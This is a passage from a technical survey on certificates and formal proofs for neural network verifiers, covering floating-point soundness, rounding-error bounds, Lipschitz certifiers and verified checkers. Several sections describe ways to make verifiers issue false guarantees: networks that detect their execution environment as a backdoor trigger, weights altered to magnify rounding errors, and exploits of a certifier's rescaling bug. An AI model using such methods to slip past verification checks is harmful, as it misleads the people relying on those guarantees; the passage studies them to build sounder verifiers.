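For the toy query, bound propagation derives b1 ≥ 1, b2 ≤ −2 and f2 ≤ 0 before any search, and the proof with two lemmas and one Farkas vector already justifies these steps. SAT solvers have justified such steps for years, for example in the transformation proof for the Pythagorean triples. This is harder for tools that rewrite more. Agate, for example, turns the network and the specification into one new model, so a certificate would also need to show that this model has a counterexample whenever the original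 query does.

### Checking the root against the network file

A checker could close much of this gap by reading the ONNX and VNN-LIB files itself. It only has to show that the values from every violating run satisfy the root constraints. The constraints don't have to describe the network exactly, because allowing extra values does not exclude any counterexample.

For a fully connected ReLU network, the check could work like this:

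1. Read the weights and constants of each layer and write down one equation per neuron.
2. Add a ReLU constraint for each neuron that has one.
3. Add the input limits and the violation condition from the VNN-LIB file.
4. Accept a constraint at the root only if it appears in this list or comes with a proof from it.

For the toy network, the list contains the equations b1 = x1 − x2, b2 = −2·f1 and y = f2, two ReLU constraints, and the limits on x1, x2 and y. The check would reject a root that assumes b1 ≤ 0.5, because nothing in the list implies that bound, but it would accept a root that omits f1 ≥ 0.

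The comparison can be exact because every stored weight is a fraction. The checker should also read decimal limits as fractions. The nearest double-precision number to 0.9 is slightly larger than 0.9, so rounding a lower limit of 0.9 would exclude some allowed inputs. If the verifier merges two layers by multiplying their weights, rounding can change the results slightly, so the verifier has to keep the original equations or prove that its constraints allow for the difference.

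To prove such a checker correct, researchers would need formal definitions of the operators it supports. Fully connected ReLU networks use only a few operators, so a useful first version may not need definitions for the whole ONNX standard. The theorem could then guarantee that the given network file has no counterexample for the query, whereas the theorem about the Imandra checker covers only the equations in Marabou's file. Roy and colleagues intend their formal semantics as a basis for verified checkers.

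Existing tools do parts of this. The APTP checker builds its constraints directly from the network file, so it does not rely on the verifier's version, but its Python code has not been formally proved correct. TorchLean converts the ONNX and VNN-LIB files into its own format and checks the bounds against a definition of the network in Lean. George and colleagues state explicitly that Lean does not prove the export step correct, though users can inspect it.

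In the meantime, a sampling test like the one in ACT could catch many gross errors. A program can run the network on thousands of allowed inputs and check that the results satisfy all the root constraints except the violation condition. This would probably expose a wrong pooling step immediately.

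## The network in exact arithmetic and the network that runs

Most certificates are about a network that computes with real numbers, but the network that runs rounds its results. Rounding inside a verifier can produce answers that are false even for real numbers. A different problem remains when the verifier and the certificate are both right about the real-valued network, because the running network can still violate the property. A "holds" answer can make one of three claims:

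- The property holds for the network computed with real numbers.
- It holds for one program that runs the network with a fixed precision and a fixed order of operations.
- It holds for every order and precision that the user's software and hardware may choose.

### A sum that depends on the order

Single precision can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2^24), but just above that only the even ones. A 1 added to 16,777,216 is therefore lost, and as in the network with the weight ω, the result depends on the order of the additions:

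| Order | Single precision | Double precision | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a neuron d adds these three constants, and the network's output is y = x + 10 − 10·d for an input x between 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, d is 1 and y equals x, so the property y ≤ 2 holds and a verifier can write a valid certificate for it. A single-precision program that adds from left to right gets d = 0 and y = x + 10, which violates the property for every input. The property holds if the program adds the two large numbers first, or if it adds the constants in any order in double precision.

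The network file does not determine which of these programs runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) notes that ONNX does not necessarily prescribe the order of operations, so the same file can give different results on different platforms. Some platforms also depart from the usual rounding rules. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that TensorFlow replaces extremely small single-precision results with zero and offers no supported way to switch this off.

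### Networks that detect where they run

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) turned such differences into an attack in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Their networks detect features of the environment they run in, such as the order and precision of the operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. Murray describes them as backdoors whose trigger is the execution environment instead of an input. Searching all inputs does not reveal such a backdoor if the verifier's arithmetic matches an environment in which the network behaves harmlessly. Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verification methods, and all of them were vulnerable.

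A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed network can produce. Interval analysis and its variants, the usual way to achieve theoretical soundness, have been proved not to guarantee practical soundness.

The sum with 16,777,216 shows why. Suppose a verifier rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, and adds the two large numbers first. No rounding occurs, so its range for d is 1 to 1, which contains the exact result but not the 0 that the left-to-right program computes.

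PyRAT's sound mode, which runs only on CPUs, also rounds outward in this way, and *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) likewise claims soundness only with respect to real arithmetic. Users can switch the mode off for speed. Not all verifiers provide even this weaker guarantee. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of current verifiers and their implementations.

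### Whether ordinary networks are affected

Verifier developers can reply that the difference rarely matters unless someone designs a network to exploit it. Murray tested this with a robustness certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), which has a machine-checked correctness proof and calculates with exact fractions. For an image, the certifier tries to prove that every image within a given Euclidean distance gets the same class.

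On ordinary networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR10, a search near the decision boundary soon found 30 false guarantees for each network. These guarantees covered distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. An attack on the certified test images at the usual distances of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 found no false guarantees. This supports the developers' reply, although the attack can miss counterexamples.

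The result changed when Murray altered the MNIST network's weights to add 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic, the two steps almost cancel, and the certifier's guarantees barely change. In single precision, the large numbers make the rounding errors about a million times greater.

The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% for the original. The certifier issued guarantees for 9,549 of 10,000 images at a distance of 0.3, and the attack refuted 24 of them. After similar changes to the other two networks, the attack refuted 204 and 370 guarantees, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. An engineer who trained the network can therefore rely on the real-valued result with more confidence than one who received the network from a stranger.

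In 2020, Jia and Rinard wrote that users who wanted sound results had few choices, especially if they deployed accelerated inference. Developers now have several ways to make a claim about the running network, but each has a substantial drawback.

### Allowing for rounding errors in a certificate

One remedy is to prove a limit on the rounding error and require the property to hold by at least that margin. By a standard result, when a neuron adds n products, the computed sum differs from the exact one by at most (1 + u)^n − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, regardless of the order of addition. In single precision, the unit roundoff u is 2^−24, or about 0.00000006, and (1 + u)^n − 1 is close to n·u as long as n·u is small. Extremely small products add a negligible extra term, and the result assumes that no number exceeds the largest one the format can represent.

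In the toy network, b1 = x1 − x2 adds two products with absolute values of at most 3 and 1, so its rounding error is at most about 2 × 4 × 0.00000006, or 0.00000048. The next neuron, b2 = −2·f1, has one product with an absolute value of at most 8, which gives the same limit. Rounding both limits up to 0.0000005 leaves room for the small terms. The ReLU adds no rounding error because it only picks the larger of two numbers.

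The equations for the running network then contain two error variables, e1 and e2, each between −0.0000005 and 0.0000005:

- x1 − x2 − b1 + e1 = 0
- −2·f1 − b2 + e2 = 0

If both ReLUs are active, the original Farkas vector (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) combines the equations into

−2·x1 + 2·x2 − b2 − 2·e1 + e2 = 0.

Without the errors, the left-hand side is at most −2. The errors can add at most 0.0000015, so the left-hand side stays negative and the case contains no counterexample. The margins in the other two cases, 1 and 0.25, are also far larger than the errors. The same proof tree therefore works for every single-precision program that computes these sums with standard rounding.

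A checker can calculate the rounding error bounds itself from the weights and the ranges of the neurons, using exact fractions, so the certificate does not have to grow. It has to work from the first layer to the last, because an error in one layer slightly widens the ranges in the next, and it has to rule out overflow. The trusted base then also includes the assumption that the hardware and libraries follow the rounding rules. An algorithm such as Winograd convolution needs its own error bound because it is not a plain sum of products.

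This approach fails if the proof has no margin. In the unsplit proof for NeuralSAT's example network, the bound on y exactly equals the limit in the property, so the proof fails with any allowance for rounding. The proof with a split has enough margin to allow for rounding.

The check also rejects the network with the switch. The absolute values of the three numbers added to compute d total about 2^25, so the error limit is about 3 × 2^−24 × 2^25 = 6, much larger than d itself. Rejection is right for a program that adds from left to right, but unnecessarily strict for one that adds the large numbers first, because the limit has to cover every order of addition.

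Low precision makes the limits useless much sooner. In half precision, u is 2^−11, so for a neuron with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, the error limit is almost half the sum of the products' absolute values.

### Lipschitz-based certification

Murray shows how such an allowance affects larger networks. The method starts from a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin between two class scores can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the margin at an image is 0.9 and L is 2, changing the image by a distance of 0.3 can reduce the margin by at most 0.6, so the class cannot change.

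The running network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The method therefore keeps the constant for the real-valued network and adds two error limits, one at the image and one for all the inputs around it. The argument has three steps:

1. The margin the program computes at a nearby input is at least the real margin there, minus the error limit for the surrounding inputs.
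2. The real margin there is at least the real margin at the image, minus L times the distance.
3. The real margin at the image is at least the margin the program computes there, minus the error limit at the image.

If the two error limits in the example are 0.01 and 0.02, the remaining margin is 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.03 = 0.27, so the guarantee still holds.

Murray gets these limits by following the error through the layers. Each layer can magnify the error it receives, and it adds new error that grows with the size of the numbers it handles. The method checks that a layer cannot overflow before applying the error formula to it.

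The table shows the share of test inputs with a guarantee in single precision. HIGGS is a dataset from particle physics, and the EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits:

| Network | Real arithmetic | Sound for floating point | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
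| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in double precision. It replaces some of the worst-case estimates with measurements of how large the values inside the network are and how far the single-precision values are from the double-precision ones. The measurements include a proved bound on the error of the double-precision run, so the result stays sound.

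The loss on CIFAR10 is large because its inputs are large relative to the distance in the guarantee. The EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers and loses only about one percentage point. In half precision, the method gave no guarantees for any network. The certifier rejected all the false guarantees that the earlier searches had found, and it gave no guarantees at the usual distances for the networks with altered weights.

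Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines without a formal proof. It is incomplete and handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

A bound propagation method can allow for rounding too. GPUPoly, part of the ERAN verifier, replaces each coefficient of its linear bounds with an interval and moves the terms of every sum to the next floating-point number in the safe direction. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) claims that this covers different rounding modes and orders of operations. The approach doubles the memory GPUPoly needs and more than doubles the number of operations.

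In Murray's tests, GPUPoly's single-precision mode proved 90.46% of images both robust and correctly classified on MNIST, but at most 0.02% on the other four image networks. GPUPoly adds a rounding allowance to each product in its analysis, and these allowances build up through the layers, whereas Murray's method adds one allowance to the final margin. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop, compared with 92 to 547 milliseconds for a more generous version of GPUPoly on a GPU.

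It is doubtful whether such limits can work for very large networks. *TAO* (2025) computes rounding limits for single operations in models such as Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. It does not carry these limits from one operation to the next, describing that as impractical for deep models. It also uses thresholds measured on typical inputs, which can detect suspicious results but do not prove a property for all inputs.

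### Sound MILP encodings and fixed-point networks

A complete verifier can include rounding errors in its search. FMIPVerify, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), does this with a MILP in which real intervals cover the possible floating-point results. According to Murray, its tests used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those in the Lipschitz experiments.

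These interval constraints are linear, so a VIPR certificate could in principle cover them. An exact solver would be especially useful because the intervals can be narrower than an ordinary solver's tolerance. Gurobi, for example, by default accepts solutions that violate a constraint by up to 0.000001, which is more than either error limit in the toy query.

Fixed-point networks avoid much of the problem. They store numbers as integers with a fixed scale, for example as multiples of 1/256. Adding integers is exact unless the result overflows, so the order of the additions doesn't matter. Rounding happens only when the program rescales a result, and the network's definition specifies how to round.

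Suppose a weight is 77/256 and an input is 128/256. The program multiplies 77 by 128 to get 9,856, then divides by 256 and discards the remainder, which gives 38. A MILP can describe this step exactly with an integer variable q and the constraints 256·q ≤ 9,856 ≤ 256·q + 255, which only q = 38 satisfies.

Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, encode quantized networks exactly as they behave on integer-only processors. On most benchmarks, their tool solved significantly more queries than bit-level SMT solvers. On queries that both could solve, it took about a tenth of the time. A "holds" answer applies to the network that runs, provided that the program uses the same rescaling rule as the encoding. It does not apply to the floating-point network from which the developer made the fixed-point one.

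### Verifying the network's code

Another option is to verify the program itself. A tool such as onnx2c converts the network into C code, which fixes the precision and the order of operations. A general software verifier then searches for an input that makes the program reach an error statement. The verifier models floating-point arithmetic bit by bit, so it needs no separate bound on rounding error.

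Analyzing a network in floating-point arithmetic can reveal failures that no analysis with real numbers would find. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. In single precision, however, Manino and colleagues found that it falls from 0.9375 for an input of 15 to about 0.9374999 for an input of about 15.000003.

They collected 912 such problems, from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and determined the correct answers in advance. For functions with one input, they could test every single-precision number. For many networks, the construction guarantees the answer, as with SAT ReLU formulas. The table shows the results of eight software verifiers with a limit of 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory for each problem:

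| Verifier | Correct "holds" | Correct "violated" | False "holds" | False "violated" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

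On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly. Most of the errors were false alarms, but PeSCo returned ten false "holds" answers, all for SAT ReLU networks. It solved none of the other problems in that category.

Many of the false alarms involved mathematical functions such as the exponential, whose code the verifiers did not have. When Manino and colleagues supplied the code, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer mistakes on these problems, but CBMC settled fewer of them. CBMC also gave 24 wrong answers on SAT ReLU networks, which use no such functions, so missing code does not explain every error.

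Scale is the main obstacle. The verifiers solved an average of 42% of the problems about single layers, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. CBMC solved 80 of the 331 problems about the largest networks, which came from VNN-COMP and have 64 to 512 neurons, and the other verifiers solved none.

Progress has not been steady. Past versions of ESBMC gave hundreds of wrong answers because of a programming error that went unnoticed until the benchmark's first edition in 2023. The 2024 version solved 162 problems and gave no wrong answers. The 2025 version solved 231 but gave ten wrong answers, and the 2026 version solved 114 and gave none. Manino and colleagues all work on ESBMC, but they used the published versions unchanged.

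Software verifiers can also output evidence for their answers, called witnesses, and the annual software verification competition penalises answers without a valid one. But the competition checks witnesses with other software verifiers, which can also make mistakes, so Manino and colleagues relied on the known answers instead.

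## Verifiers that certify each answer and verifiers proved correct

With certificates, the verifier can contain errors because a checker examines each of its answers. Developers can also prove the verifier itself correct and do without certificates. The two strategies give different guarantees:

- A certifying verifier outputs a certificate with each "holds". For every query and every certificate, if the checker accepts the certificate, the query has no counterexample.
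- A formally verified verifier comes with a machine-checked proof about its own code. For every query, if the program returns "holds", the query has no counterexample.

The guarantee for a certifying verifier depends only on the checker, so developers can rewrite the verifier without affecting the guarantee. A proof about the verifier's code may fail after any change to that code.

Neither guarantee ensures that the verifier reaches an answer, since a verifier that always returns "unknown" never returns a false "holds". A proof about the code can also show that the program always returns "holds" or "violated". A certificate covers only one query, so it doesn't show that the verifier will succeed on the next.

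### Certifying algorithms and proof-carrying code

A certifying algorithm returns a result with evidence that makes the result easy to check, as McConnell, Mehlhorn, Näher and Schweitzer explain in their survey *Certifying Algorithms* (2011). Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18, and adds that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The user confirms that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation is true. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger. These checks show that the result is correct even if the program has bugs. The alternative is to prove the program correct for every pair of numbers.

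In Necula's proof-carrying code, from the 1990s, the author of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys certain safety rules, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The user's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the user does not have to trust the author.

A certificate for a "holds" answer is both evidence for a single output of the verifier and a proof about a program, the neural network, that covers all allowed inputs. The meaning of "proof-carrying code" has since widened. Komendantskaya uses the term for any language in which people can write both programs and proofs about them, such as Agda and Rocq. In that sense, it also covers formally verified verifiers.

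### A robustness certifier proved correct in Dafny

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, proved a robustness certifier correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether a program meets its written specification. They proved that if the program certifies an output vector for some distance, every input that produces this output keeps its class under all changes up to that distance.

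The program computes a Lipschitz bound for each pair of classes once per network. It then certifies an output if the highest score exceeds every other score by more than the bound for that pair multiplied by the distance.

The Lipschitz bound is a product of operator norms. A layer's operator norm is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. ReLUs never increase distances, so they add no factor. For example, a network might have one hidden neuron, f = ReLU(3·x1 + 4·x2), and the scores f and −f. The first layer stretches distances by at most √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the difference between the scores is 2f, so the bound is 2 × 5 = 10. The input x1 = 0, x2 = 1 gives the scores 4 and −4, which differ by 8, so the program certifies every distance below 8/10 = 0.8.

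In this network, the first score is never lower than the second. If ties go to the first class, no change to the input can alter the classification. The program still fails to certify a distance of 1, so it is not a complete verifier. It never splits a query or searches for a counterexample, and its failure to certify a distance does not show whether a counterexample exists within that distance.

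Large matrices have no simple formula for the operator norm, so programs approximate it. The common power method repeatedly applies the matrix to a starting vector and measures how much the vector stretches. This approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives an invalid bound. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. For a matrix that multiplies one coordinate by 3 and the other by 4, the operator norm is 4:

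| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power method, starting from (1, 1) | 3.54 | 3.78 | 3.92 |
| Gram iteration | 5.00 | 4.28 | 4.05 |

The program calculates with exact fractions. To keep them short, it truncates the matrix entries to 16 decimal places at each step and adds a bound on the resulting error.

The Dafny proof assumes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two standard facts about matrix norms without proving them. The theorem also treats the network as a function on real numbers, although the output vector is computed with rounding. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms, though Tobler and colleagues expect these would be easy to add.

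On a laptop, computing the bounds took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR10 network, whose inputs are about four times as large. After that, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds, regardless of the network's size. The program follows the design of an unverified certifier by Leino and colleagues and certified nearly as many test images, with a difference of 0.02 percentage points on MNIST, 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.30 on CIFAR10. On MNIST, 1.72% of the test images withstood every attack tried but received no certificate, so a perfect method could certify at most that many more.

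### Errors in the unverified certifier

Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the certifier by Leino and colleagues issue false guarantees:

- The code rescales a vector by dividing it by its length. To avoid dividing by zero, it first adds one billionth to the length. If the length is much smaller than that, the vector shrinks and the Lipschitz bound comes out too low.
- If all the scores in an output are equal, the code certifies the output for every distance. Such an input lies exactly on the border between classes.
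- If the weights are extremely small, rounding turns the Lipschitz bounds into 0, and the code certifies everything.

To exploit the rescaling error, they trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The unverified certifier reported that the network classified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images correctly and robustly at a distance of 1.58. Attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.

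A proof about the code rules out all three errors, but a certificate could also have exposed the low bounds. A number c is a valid bound on the operator norm of a matrix M if the difference c²‖v‖² − ‖Mv‖² is never negative for any vector v. For the matrix in the table, c = 4.05 gives a difference of about 7.40·v1² + 0.40·v2², which is never negative. The power method's value of 3.92 gives about 6.37·v1² − 0.63·v2², which is negative for the vector (0, 1). A certifying version could therefore use the fast power method, raise its result slightly and output the difference as a sum of squares. A checker would only have to confirm, in exact arithmetic, that the sum equals the difference.

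The error with equal scores is in the final comparison, so a checker would have to repeat that step as well.

### Proving the rules but not the code

Verifiers based on bound propagation have a rule for each type of operation, such as the upper and lower lines for a ReLU. Researchers usually prove new rules sound by hand. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, automate these proofs. A developer writes the rules in a small language called ConstraintFlow, and a program called ProveSound translates the question of whether they are sound into queries for an SMT solver.

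For an unstable ReLU, the upper line is u·(b − l)/(u − l), where l and u are the bounds on the input b. The solver looks for values of l, b and u that put ReLU(b) above this line, and there are none. If the developer had forgotten the constant term and written u·b/(u − l), the solver could return l = −1, b = 1 and u = 1, where the faulty line is 0.5 but the ReLU is 1.

Because the result has to apply to networks of any shape, ProveSound reasons about a symbolic network containing only the neurons a rule refers to, and makes no assumptions about the rest. If a rule refers to neurons further back, ProveSound adds them too. For operations with many inputs, such as weighted sums, it uses a fixed, sufficiently large number of neurons.

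If a rule repeats a substitution until it reaches the input layer, developers still have to supply a statement that remains true after every repetition. If a rule calls an external solver, ProveSound assumes the solver's answer is correct.

Singh and colleagues separate the rules from the code because libraries such as auto_LiRPA are large and use complicated programming techniques. The code can therefore be wrong even when the rule is proved correct. For example, ProveSound could accept a correct rule for average pooling while auto_LiRPA assumed the wrong step size for the window. The proofs also do not cover rounding on the GPU.

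With automatic soundness checks, rules can also come from an unreliable source. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), a language model proposes rules and automatic checkers test them. When a rule is unsound, the model receives the rule and a counterexample and tries again.

### Proofs in Isabelle, Rocq and Lean

A fast, complete network verifier with a machine-checked proof of its code may not exist yet. Work in proof assistants covers only parts of such a verifier, such as interval propagation in Lean and the theory behind Murray's certifier in Rocq. George and colleagues also cite tools by Brucker and Stell that import networks into Isabelle and prove properties of them there.

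A complete verifier would be much easier to prove correct if it tried every combination of ReLU phases and solved each linear program in exact arithmetic. But for an ACAS Xu network, it would have to solve up to 2^300 linear programs. Real verifiers finish because they skip almost all of these cases, and a proof of their correctness would have to justify every method they use to skip cases.

### How the two strategies compare

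| | Certifying verifier | Formally verified verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted base | Checker, its compiler and the code that reads the query | Proof tool, axioms, compiler and the code that reads the query |
| Cost for each answer | Writing and checking a certificate | No certificate, but often slower code |
| Work after a change to the verifier | None if the certificate format stays the same | Repairing the proof |
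| Use of GPUs | Unrestricted, because the checker does not trust their results | Needs a proof or an assumption about the GPU's arithmetic |
| Effect of a programming error | The checker rejects the certificate | The proof fails before release |

GPUs make it especially hard to prove a verifier's code correct. TorchLean can call GPU routines, but Lean cannot prove anything about what happens inside them. George and colleagues therefore specify what each routine should compute and under which conditions, including the rounding mode and the order of additions. If they have only tested that a routine meets its specification, they record that as an assumption. A certifying verifier needs no such assumption, since a wrong number from the GPU can at worst produce a bad certificate, which the checker would reject.

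Proving a program correct also takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, according to an estimate cited by Tobler and colleagues. A developer who changes the search every week would have to keep repairing the proof. Advocates of formal verification can reply that a simpler design needs a smaller proof. The Dafny certifier lost little accuracy on the networks it supports, but it does no search, which is the hardest part of a complete verifier.

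The main objection to certificates is that they require extra computation for every answer, and users may still end up without a valid one. A verifier can work for hours and then run out of memory, or the checker can reject its certificate because of one rounded multiplier. Formal verification suits programs that must answer many small questions quickly. For example, the Dafny certifier can check each output of a network in use, where a long certificate for every output would be impractical.

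Certificates are useful to people who did not run the verifier. PyRAT, for example, is closed source, so outsiders cannot inspect its code. If it produced certificates, a regulator could check them without access to the program. If the verifier were instead proved correct, the regulator would have to know that the sender had run the proved version, or repeat the run.

The two strategies also differ in how users can find errors in the trusted base. If a verifier produces a certificate for each answer, other people can check that certificate with a second checker. In a formally verified verifier, a false axiom or a compiler error could affect many answers without warning, though users can reduce this risk by testing the program against other verifiers.

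### Vibecheck

Vibecheck illustrates the risk of relying on a verifier that has not been proved correct and produces no certificates. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It combines several ways of computing bounds with a GPU-based branch-and-bound search and a MILP solver.

According to Ladner and colleagues, Vibecheck came second in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0 and ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. It returned "holds" 1,947 times and "violated" 1,161 times, and it does not appear in the list of incorrect results. nnenum, an older tool that Wehbe and Bak also work on, has 58 entries in that list, though some or all may be invalid counterexamples rather than false "holds" answers.

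This record is real evidence. The organisers accepted 204 "holds" answers from SobolBox, which samples inputs and proves nothing, and listed two incorrect results separately. If both were "holds" answers, about 1% of its "holds" answers were wrong. At that rate, Vibecheck would have given about 19 wrong "holds" answers. The comparison is rough because the two tools answered different queries.

The record is weaker evidence about the code that produces "holds" answers than the totals suggest. That code can only make a detectable mistake on a query that has a counterexample, and Vibecheck found a counterexample itself on most of these queries. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 1,182 queries, so apart from borderline cases, there were at least 21 queries for which it found one and Vibecheck did not. Vibecheck did not return "holds" for any of them, but this is a much smaller test than 1,947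 answers without a recorded error.

Queries with hidden counterexamples would be a better test. Vibecheck took part in every benchmark, including SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, but the organisers recorded a false "holds" only if another tool found a counterexample. Anyone can compare Vibecheck's published results with the known answers for the 50 satisfiable SAT ReLU formulas. If Wehbe and Bak also tested their code against results from earlier competitions, they would have fixed the errors that other tools can expose, but errors that no tool exposes could remain.

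Even a perfect result on these tests would cover only the benchmark queries. A certificate would confirm the answer to an engineer's own query, even if no other tool can solve it. A proof that the code is correct would apply to all future queries, but it would have to cover the GPU search and the MILP solver.

Certificates are more practical for Vibecheck than a proof of its code, because an AI assistant can rewrite large parts of a program in a day and each rewrite could break the proof. A certificate checker does not depend on who wrote the verifier or how often it changes. If Vibecheck splits on ReLU phases, it could record the phases at each leaf, as NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN have done in the APTP format. Results from its MILP solver would need certificates of their own.

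But the same assistant might also write the checker and repeat its misunderstandings there. The developers could avoid this by using a checker from another group, or by proving the checker correct. An assistant could even write that proof, because the proof tool rejects any invalid step. People would still have to check that the theorem and its definitions state the right property.

### Combining the two strategies

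A program can run an unverified solver, pass its certificate to a formally verified checker, and return "holds" only if the checker accepts. This combination meets the definition of a formally verified verifier. The correctness proof only has to cover the checker, so developers can change the solver freely. Marabou with the Imandra checker by Desmartin and colleagues comes close to this design for proofs without lemmas.

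Developers can also prove the general rules once and then certify only how the verifier applies them. TorchLean works this way, since its main theorem covers any bounding method whose rules someone has proved sound in Lean. An SMT solver could test a checker's fixed list of rules the way ProveSound tests bounding rules. If Marabou's rule that derives ReLU(b) ≤ c from b ≤ c lacked its condition on c, the solver could return the counterexample b = −2 and c = −1, where ReLU(b) = 0 exceeds c.

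A slow, formally verified solver could also handle the parts of a search that the checker rejects. In Marabou's first experiments, the SMT solver cvc5 handled 77 rejected leaves in less than 20 seconds each. A formally verified solver 100 times slower would need at most about 43 hours for all 77, and it could work on them in parallel.
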